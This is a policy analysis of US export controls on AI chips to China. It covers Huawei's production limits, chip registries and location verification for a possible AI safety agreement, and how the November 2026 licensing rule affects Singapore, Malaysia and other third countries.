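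The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and Chinese companies are still learning to make it in volume. Epoch AI considers the supply of this memory the tightest limit on Huawei's production in the near term, even though Huawei also uses foreign stockpiles, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that China is also short of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, and that the gap between demand and supply is widening.

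The last obstacle is software, because most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have to adapt their work to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. DeepSeek has shown that a skilled team can adapt the code for running a model. Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a single fault can interrupt them all. Huawei is trying to compensate for weaker chips by linking up to 100,000 of them in one cluster, but such a cluster needs more of the scarce memory.

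### How far behind Chinese production is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

In an article, the Council on Foreign Relations reached similar figures of about 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. It deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than public estimates suggested, including two million in 2026. The share falls even though Huawei's output doubles each year, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

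These figures compare two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, and China has other chipmakers as well as the American chips it has already bought. Another measure of the gap is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

All these estimates depend on production figures that Huawei and SMIC don't publish in full. A breakthrough in Chinese memory chips would make the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 too pessimistic, but it would hardly change output in 2026.

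### Whether the controls have worked

The best-known case against the controls is *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, November 2024), which examined the published code of Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that performed as well as leading open models of the time. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which were then legal to sell to China. It made up for the weaker chips with known techniques, such as using only part of the model for each token, storing numbers less precisely, and dividing the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had eroded the American advantage in hardware, and that restricting one chip after another was futile.

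Their example shows that the 2023 thresholds still let a capable training chip through, but not that the number of chips has stopped mattering, because American developers can use the same techniques on far more hardware. Chinese companies' later behaviour also suggests that the number still matters. They tried to order millions of Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, and by October 2026 the unofficial price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

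The case that the controls slowed China is strongest for chipmaking tools. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by the historian Chris Miller, finds that restrictions on these tools significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. Miller assesses the controls separately by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its AI models, and its sales of AI infrastructure, and these distinctions explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues looked at models, where Chinese developers have stayed fairly close, while Chris McGuire, who defends the controls in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, looked at hardware, where China is further behind.

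The controls could also work for some years and then fail. Tech Policy Press has published the argument that they delay China and cost it money but will leave the United States with a stronger competitor. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* judged in early 2025 that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and the figures for 2026 fit that judgement. Whether the delay is worth the risk of a stronger Chinese industry later depends on how much the United States gains from a few years' lead, which chip statistics don't measure.

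Smuggling and rented computing power relieve some of the pressure on Chinese companies to switch to Chinese chips. A company that can train its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Beijing has also made use of offshore computing, according to James, by requiring companies to keep outside mainland China most of the H200s that Washington allows them. The American limits on remote access announced in November 2026 could therefore lead more companies to buy from Huawei, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

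## What a separate Chinese chip supply does to cooperation

A Chinese chip industry can affect cooperation on AI safety long before it catches up with Nvidia. It leaves Washington with less to offer Beijing in a bargain and makes an agreement harder to verify, but it could also make Beijing more willing to sign one.

### The value of access to foreign chips

Suppose China wants 10 units of computing power a year. If it makes 2 itself, access to foreign chips could provide up to 8 more, and Washington can ask for a lot in return. If China makes 8, access could provide at most 2 more, so Washington can ask for less.

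These numbers are illustrative, but figures for 2026 allow a rough estimate. An H200 has roughly twice the raw speed of Huawei's 950PR, so the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered equaled about 4 million Huawei chips. Huawei's planned output of 750,000 was therefore about 16% of the combined total, or 1.6 units out of 10. This probably overstates China's dependence, because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and companies that expect a shortage often order more than they need.

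Growth in China's chip industry doesn't reduce American leverage if China's demand for chips grows by more than its output. If demand rose from 10 units to 40 while output rose from 2 to 10, China would meet a larger share of its demand itself but would want 30 units from abroad instead of 8.

However, leverage depends on how much Beijing wants the chips, and it may want them much less than Chinese companies do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records released by a House committee chairman. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Beijing's own limit was reportedly much lower. Beijing is turning away chips its own companies have ordered, so it is unlikely to make large safety commitments to get them.

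Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might tempt Beijing more, but Congress may prevent the president from offering them. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block their sale to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

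Chipmaking machines may give more lasting leverage than chips, since China is further from replacing them. Selling China a machine would use up some of that leverage, because the machine would produce chips for years, but it would also need maintenance. Eastland reports that the latest version of another bill, the Match Act, would require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Washington could renew or withhold that permission depending on how well China kept an agreement, although this would give Beijing another reason to build its own machines.

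### Checking an agreement through chips

If the two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size without testing them for dangerous abilities, each would want to know whether the other was secretly training one. Large training runs need thousands of chips, so inspectors could look for the chips instead of the model.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number in a registry, recording each change of owner, and auditing chips at random. If 1% of registered chips are missing, inspectors who look for 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), even if the registry lists millions. But these audits cannot detect chips that their maker never registered.

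Inspectors could also check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place signals the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

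A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A busy chip couldn't solve its puzzle in time, so a late answer would suggest an unreported training run without revealing the run's content.

Other mechanisms would limit the chip itself. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list several, including a cap on the number of operations, a licence that the chip needs to keep working, and a restriction that lets a chip communicate only with a fixed set of others, so that nobody could assemble a larger cluster. They concede that not all of the mechanisms that require hardware changes are ready for use.

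All of these methods need the chipmaker's help. Nvidia can put a secret key in its own chips, for example, but not in Huawei's. If a system covered only American chips, inspectors would learn less about China as Huawei's sales grew.

The table shows how many unregistered Huawei chips it would take to complete a training run in 90 days, assuming each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is half the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H800.

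| Size of training run, in operations | Huawei chips needed | Time to make them at the planned 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 64,000 | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 640,000 | 10 months |
| 10²⁸ | 6.4 million | Over 8 years |

Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A registry that omitted Huawei's chips could not enforce that threshold in China.

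### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks for its own purposes. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling American chips to China. Chipmakers would have to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that one had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The original Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the checks.

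The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in early 2026, after a separate committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had put the act into its annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's unnamed sources said that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. As of 4 December the act was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

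Eastland says the current text requires either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory, which is looser than the original. Chip companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

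TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds", 2026) explains that a program on each server sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations. It also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, but can't confirm those chips' identity in this way. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will check location.

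The act could help a future agreement by showing whether location checks work on hundreds of thousands of chips. But the information would go to an American company and the American government, and neither has a reason to share it with China. The checks would also give Beijing no information about chips inside the United States, and it would surely want that before accepting limits of its own.

### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

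China has already objected to the idea of the US tracking chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government said it would let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to access it. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

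Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company argued that hackers would find and use any secret way in. But a commentary account linked to Chinese state television told readers that the H20 was not safe.

Beijing's motives are hard to judge, because the accusation also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion had some basis. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, and Export Compliance Daily notes that some American commentators and policymakers had suggested putting kill switches in exported chips. A location check reveals only where a chip is, but a licence that the chip needs to keep working is a kill switch by design. The strongest tools for enforcing an agreement are therefore the ones China has most reason to fear in an American chip.

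Some objections are technical. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American policy group, compares the act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave the authorities a way to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The group also calls location checks unreliable.

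The two governments could in theory share control of a mechanism through what Sastry and colleagues call "multiparty control", in which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties approved it. Either country could then stop the other from training a large model by refusing approval. Each would also have to let the other's engineers examine its chips for a hidden way around the system. After the H20 dispute, it's hard to imagine either government agreeing to that soon.

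### Estimating Chinese compute from outside

Even without an agreement, foreigners can estimate China's computing power partly from chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from China, and the licensing records released in November list approvals by company, such as 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

These records are incomplete, because a licence does not prove that chips were delivered and smuggled chips go unreported. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. But outsiders can still learn far more from the records than they know about Huawei's production.

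To estimate how many chips a Chinese factory makes, analysts need to know how many silicon wafers it processes and what share of the chips work. At the two defect rates used as examples in the previous section, one wafer yields 15 or 49 good chips. An analyst who knew the number of wafers but not the defect rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. Records of imported memory and chipmaking machines help narrow the range for now, but they will become less useful as China makes more of these itself.

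Analysts could miss a training run even with a much smaller error. If they underestimated Huawei's 2026 output by 10%, they would leave 75,000 chips uncounted, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 64,000.

Satellites can still photograph the buildings and power lines of large data centres, so outsiders can probably find a site as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. They may not know how many chips it contains or what they are used for. Several smaller sites would be harder to find.

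The American limits on remote access could make Chinese companies' use of AI chips even harder for outsiders to monitor. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves records with the data centre, and Belfield suggests that auditors could receive regular usage reports from the largest centres. If the November 2026 rule pushes the company to use Huawei's chips in China, only Chinese authorities are likely to see such records.

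Poor estimates of a rival's chips could make both governments more cautious about sharing, since officials may plan for the highest plausible number. They could also make a crisis more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future in which countries slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage, and warns that this might be stable only while governments can see one another's projects well.

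### Safety tools on two kinds of chip

If Chinese and American developers use different chips, their safety researchers might find it harder to use each other's tools. The difficulty depends on how closely a tool interacts with the hardware. Most AI researchers write programs in PyTorch, a framework that passes the calculations to Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. Huawei provides an adapter for PyTorch, so ordinary programs often need only small changes. Programs tuned by hand for Nvidia's processors are harder to move, because Huawei's processors divide up the work differently.

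Most safety tests should be easy to use with models on Chinese chips. Inspect, the British testing software, sends questions to a model as text and scores the replies, so it works whatever chip the model runs on. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, are more likely to need changes. Many are PyTorch programs that record the numbers passing between a model's layers, and these should run on both Nvidia and Chinese chips. But faster tools for large models often include code written for Nvidia's chips, and somebody would have to rewrite that code for Chinese ones.

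The same test could still give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When a model gives two words almost the same probability, a difference that small can change its answer. Developers also compress models to suit particular chips, which could affect a model's behaviour more.

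Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same safety test to one open model, such as DeepSeek's V4, on both kinds of chip. If the scores differed no more than they do between repeated tests on one chip, testers could ignore the hardware.

Checking how a developer trained a model is harder. Under one proposed method, an inspector repeats part of the training and compares the results, which works best on the same kind of chip the developer used. American law may restrict this when the chip is Chinese. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls. It made an exception for people who examine a chip to find out what it can do, but that may not cover an American institute that wants to use one to run safety tests.

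### Why self-sufficiency might help

If China made its own chips, it would have less to fear from American restrictions, so the worry about being held back that Sarah Beran noticed in Track Two talks might fade. Self-sufficiency would remove a large grievance, though others, such as the Entity List and the controls on chipmaking tools, could remain.

A separate chip supply would deprive Washington of leverage, but it would also give Beijing less reason to hold out for a concession. In the earlier simple model, State B held out for a 20% chance of a concession worth 15. If B made most of its own chips, the same concession might be worth only 3, and waiting would be worth 0.6 instead of 3. B's benefit of 3 from taking part would then exceed its total cost of 1.6, so it would join.

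Limits on computing power might be easier to agree on if the United States and China had similar amounts of it. Suppose the United States has 100 units and China has 4. The United States would refuse a limit of 4 units each, because it would have to give up 96 while China gave up none. China would refuse to cut both by half, because it would still be behind, with 2 units against 50. If both had 100, they could agree on 50 each and remain equal.

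Nuclear history gives this argument some support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But by then each could also use satellites to count the other's missile silos. Chinese chip production would bring China closer to equality with the United States, but it would also make AI chips harder to count.

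China's chip supply is also far from matching that of the United States, as estimates of Huawei's output show. For several years, China may have enough of its own chips to evade checks that cover only American ones, but too few to be willing to accept the same limits as the United States.

### How long the supply chain can enforce an agreement

Some researchers want to use the present AI chip supply chain to enforce an international agreement before other countries can replace it. Belfield points out that each civilian product that nuclear exporters control because it could help make weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making an AI chip. Each Chinese company that succeeds in replacing a foreign supplier adds to the number that can carry out one of these steps.

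| Proposal | Purpose | Role of chips | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Make countries regulate the most advanced AI | Only countries whose rules an international agency has certified may import advanced chips | A continuing need for imports |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Stop training above a threshold | Limits inside chips, tracking of owners and parts, and controls on exports and production | Chipmakers that accept the limits |
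| Barnett and Scher | Build the ability to halt advanced AI development, then use it | Restrictions on specialised chips and monitoring of data centres | Agreement to a halt that covers Chinese chips too |

Of the three plans, Belfield's gives China the least reason to take part once China can supply its own chips, because the main reward is access to chips. The plan would also require the United States to sell certified countries chips that it now refuses to sell to China. The other two plans rely more on a shared fear of advanced AI, which could persuade Beijing even if it needed no foreign chips.

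Al Ramiah and colleagues think the opportunity could close "possibly within just a few years". Barnett and Scher are less certain, and list how long a country would take to produce its own AI chips among their open research questions. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, so the opportunity could pass before they exist.

The answer also depends on the size of the training runs that an agreement would restrict. Refusing to sell China chips can no longer prevent a run of 10²⁶ operations, since Huawei plans to make enough chips each month for one such run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would need more than eight times Huawei's planned output for 2026. But if Huawei met that target, doubled its output every year and reserved all of those chips for the run, it would have enough by early 2029. A shortage of memory could delay that date, and faster chips could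 bring it forward. Better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with smaller runs, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to lower the agreement's threshold quickly.

An agreement that lasted beyond that date would need Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to register their own products. Beijing would probably ask Nvidia to register its chips in American data centres, which the Chip Security Act would not cover.

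## Allies and third countries under the controls

Chips are a weak bargaining tool with China, which has been turning away chips its own companies ordered. Most other countries have no chipmaker comparable to Huawei, so Washington could ask more of them. It could refuse to sell chips to governments that didn't test AI models or report incidents. But a country that resents such terms could turn to Chinese suppliers and Chinese-led forums, and might then share less with the United States.

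### The country tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration's diffusion framework sorted the world into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the first as the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Buyers there faced few limits. The third tier was Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland and Singapore.

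BIS gave each middle-tier country a quota measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 15,800. The quota of 790 million TPP was enough for about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy.

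According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the framework was meant to reward those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, the main conditions concerned security, such as the new requirements for storing advanced chips mentioned in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Governments do not seem to have had the option of earning a larger quota by testing models or reporting incidents. BIS put Singapore and Kenya in the middle tier, although both had joined the international network of AI safety institutes two months earlier.

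The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the framework, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing in many middle-tier countries, warned that these countries would turn to China. The Trump administration withdrew the framework before companies had to comply, so nobody can tell whether the tiers would have changed what these countries shared. No government appears to have left a safety project in protest.

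### The rule of November 2026

The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 formally repealed the tiers. It also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them to China. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

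BIS will judge each application on its merits, partly by how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials coordinate with BIS on enforcement. BIS also said that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. These five governments therefore have a strong incentive to help enforce the chip controls, but the rule gives them no similar incentive to cooperate on AI safety.

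The other main part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips would exceed this limit. The supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator will not say, BIS presumes the supplier knew. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites. They also have to count customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

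The limit still leaves room for safety research. At the speed assumed earlier for the similar H800, 757 chips could train DeepSeek's V3 model in about four months. Testing a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a Chinese safety team could rent enough in Malaysia to test a very large model. However, the limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so commercial customers might use it up. An operator might also decide that a small research contract did not justify checking who owned the laboratory.

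Data centres that already supply Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant volume", according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

BIS also reinterpreted a rule from 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now says suppliers have always needed a licence if Chinese companies would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who broke this rule to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously said its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity.

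This could give data centre operators and their Chinese customers a reason to keep quiet about AI incidents. Reporting one might reveal that the operator had rented chips to Chinese companies for years, which it had thought was legal but BIS now says was not. There is no known case of this.

### What governments have traded for chips

The clearest recent deals are in the Persian Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, the Emirati company that had removed its Huawei equipment, and Humain, a Saudi company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and both had to meet security and reporting requirements. A separate rule in July 2026 gave the United Arab Emirates favourable treatment, and according to A&O Shearman, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security now presumes it will approve licences for that country.

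None of the published terms covers safety tests or incident reports. G42 did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, a month after Microsoft announced an investment in it that came with security assurances to both governments. But G42 might well have signed without access to chips, since the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same commitments and got no chips for it.

Agreements that cover safety testing are mostly with close allies. In September and October 2025, the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that included joint work between their AI safety institutes and the American one. All three countries had been in the top tier, so they did not need to offer safety work to get chips.

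| Country | Access to chips | What it has accepted or offered | Safety tests or incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Licences usually approved | Security and reporting requirements for buyers | None apparent |
| Saudi Arabia | Large sale approved in 2025 | Security and reporting requirements for the buyer | None apparent |
| Malaysia | Licence needed unless the recipient is American | Its own permits for re-exporting American AI chips | None apparent |
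| Singapore | The same | Help with American checks | None in return for chips, though it does safety work anyway |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea | Few limits | Joint work between safety institutes | Shared work on testing |

Cooperation with allies can break down for reasons other than chip controls. In December 2025, newspapers reported that Washington had paused its technology agreement with Britain because of trade disputes. The two countries' institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Britain's exemption from the chip controls did not exempt it from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

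These cases suggest that Washington could probably get some safety commitments from countries that want chips, but it has chosen to ask for other things. Sheehan's worry that a government will do safety work badly if its only motive is getting chips applies here too, but less to incident reports, which American officials could have made a condition of the Gulf sales without giving up much.

### Whether restrictions push countries towards China

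In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips, days after BIS had warned that using those chips could break American rules. Her office withdrew the statement almost at once, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Two months later, Malaysia began to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. The threat of American penalties seems to have influenced Malaysia more than any resentment of the controls.

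Malaysia reacted similarly to the 2026 rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 and would lose a great deal if American suppliers left. In Brazil, The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) had found no official response by 17 November. The newspaper also mentions an earlier Brazilian offer of minerals for chips, another example of a government bargaining with something other than safety.

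Chinese suppliers could not replace Nvidia in these countries soon, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. But governments can still run Chinese open models on whatever chips are available, and Chinese companies are eager to sell them AI applications.

South-East Asian governments are interested in cooperating with both the United States and China. On 17 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that ASEAN had agreed to China's proposal to make 2027 a year of ASEAN–China AI cooperation. He suggested that it could cover self-driving vehicles, industrial AI and advanced manufacturing, with attention to cybersecurity and data privacy, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. His suggestions did not include testing the most advanced models. He spoke a day after BIS released its rule, so the rule is unlikely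 to have caused the agreement.

It is too early to see slower effects of the 2026 rule. A government might keep complying while it invests in Chinese alternatives, so that it can switch once they are good enough, as China did before 2022.

### Singapore's position

Singapore has more to lose than most countries from having to choose between the United States and China. It hosted the 2025 meeting at which American and Chinese scientists agreed on priorities for safety research, and it has supplied software for joint tests by the AI safety institutes. Much of the trade in AI chips also goes through Singapore on paper. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's worldwide chip revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were for use there. Most went directly to other countries.

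American officials accuse Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of using the city as a transit point for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Kevin Chen, an analyst at a Singapore research institute, cites reports that a network of companies linked to Megaspeed sent at least $7.5 billion worth of chips there. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen argues that the new rule reflects real American anger over security and that Singapore should not treat it as another trade dispute.

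Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, and that June it helped BIS inspect the company's equipment and documents. But it got less help in return. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that the American server maker Supermicro had provided very little information and that Singapore had told American officials about this, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Wong later said of what Singapore had requested from Washington that "not all of it was forthcoming".

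Singapore nevertheless responded to the 2026 rule by offering more cooperation. Wong said the next day that the government could help American officials check how companies were using chips. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that Teo spoke to Under Secretary Kessler about keeping "trusted access" to American technology, and that they agreed to work on practical arrangements. On 23 November, the United States moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Wong said the following day that the two governments were developing a way for America to "do its own enforcement" in Singapore.

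The exemption for American companies puts Singaporean companies at a disadvantage. In *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore told The Business Times that "two companies in the same building" could face different rules if their headquarters were in different countries. Singtel, the local telecoms company, rents AI computing mostly to public bodies and research agencies. It expects little immediate effect because two-thirds of its planned capacity is already in place, but it will need licences that an American competitor does not. The rule could therefore delay some Singaporean research, although nobody has reported a delay yet.

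Washington has begun to reward Singapore, at least with praise. On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said that he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. He added that knowing where a chip is answers only half the question, according to Head Topics' *US Official Says Singapore Will Set Standard for Trusted AI Data Centres*. Such a standard could sensibly require incident reports, since a data centre's operator may be the first to notice that a customer's AI agents are misbehaving. But Helberg's reported remarks were about keeping technology from untrustworthy users, so the standard may never cover incident reporting.

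Singapore's value as a host for safety talks depends on Chinese scientists trusting it too. The new rule does not stop them from attending a conference there, but if American inspectors regularly check Singaporean data centres for Chinese customers, Beijing may come to see the city as part of the American control system. Wong may have had this in mind when he insisted that Singapore does not enforce America's export controls. There is no sign so far that Chinese scientists are staying away, and how many attend the next large safety meeting would be better evidence than officials' statements.

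### Chinese-led and American-led groupings

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Members would exchange technology and expertise and try to align their rules and technical standards. Chinese officials stressed help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang presented the organisation as open to all countries and warned in the same speech that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The chip controls help China make this case to governments that BIS has listed as suspects.

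The organisation could also deal with safety. An action plan that China published on the same day called for countries to test AI systems for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The incident channel that China later agreed with the United States has similar aims, but the plan did not specify what members would have to disclose. Countries with few advanced models would have little to report at first, so much would depend on whether Chinese developers shared their test results.

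The United States has organised its partners mainly around the supply of chips. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping that Helberg oversees. Early members included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. They agreed to work together on supply chains, from minerals to data centres, and to protect sensitive technology. These countries share test results mostly through their safety institutes, not through Pax Silica.

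Membership in Pax Silica has not guaranteed good treatment. Singapore was a member when BIS named it in the 2026 rule. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also immediately disrupts business for Israeli designers of advanced chips that BIS has not already approved, because they can't qualify for an exemption open to designers in many other allied countries.

A country could join both groupings, and it might help safety cooperation by passing on testing methods that one side had published and the other had not adopted. Sensitive test results would be harder to pass on, because a government that wants American chips now has to show BIS that it is a reliable partner against China. Its officials may wonder how sending those results to an organisation in Shanghai would look in Washington. The chip rules do not forbid this, so BIS could remove much of the doubt by stating clearly that safety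 exchanges will not count against a licence application.
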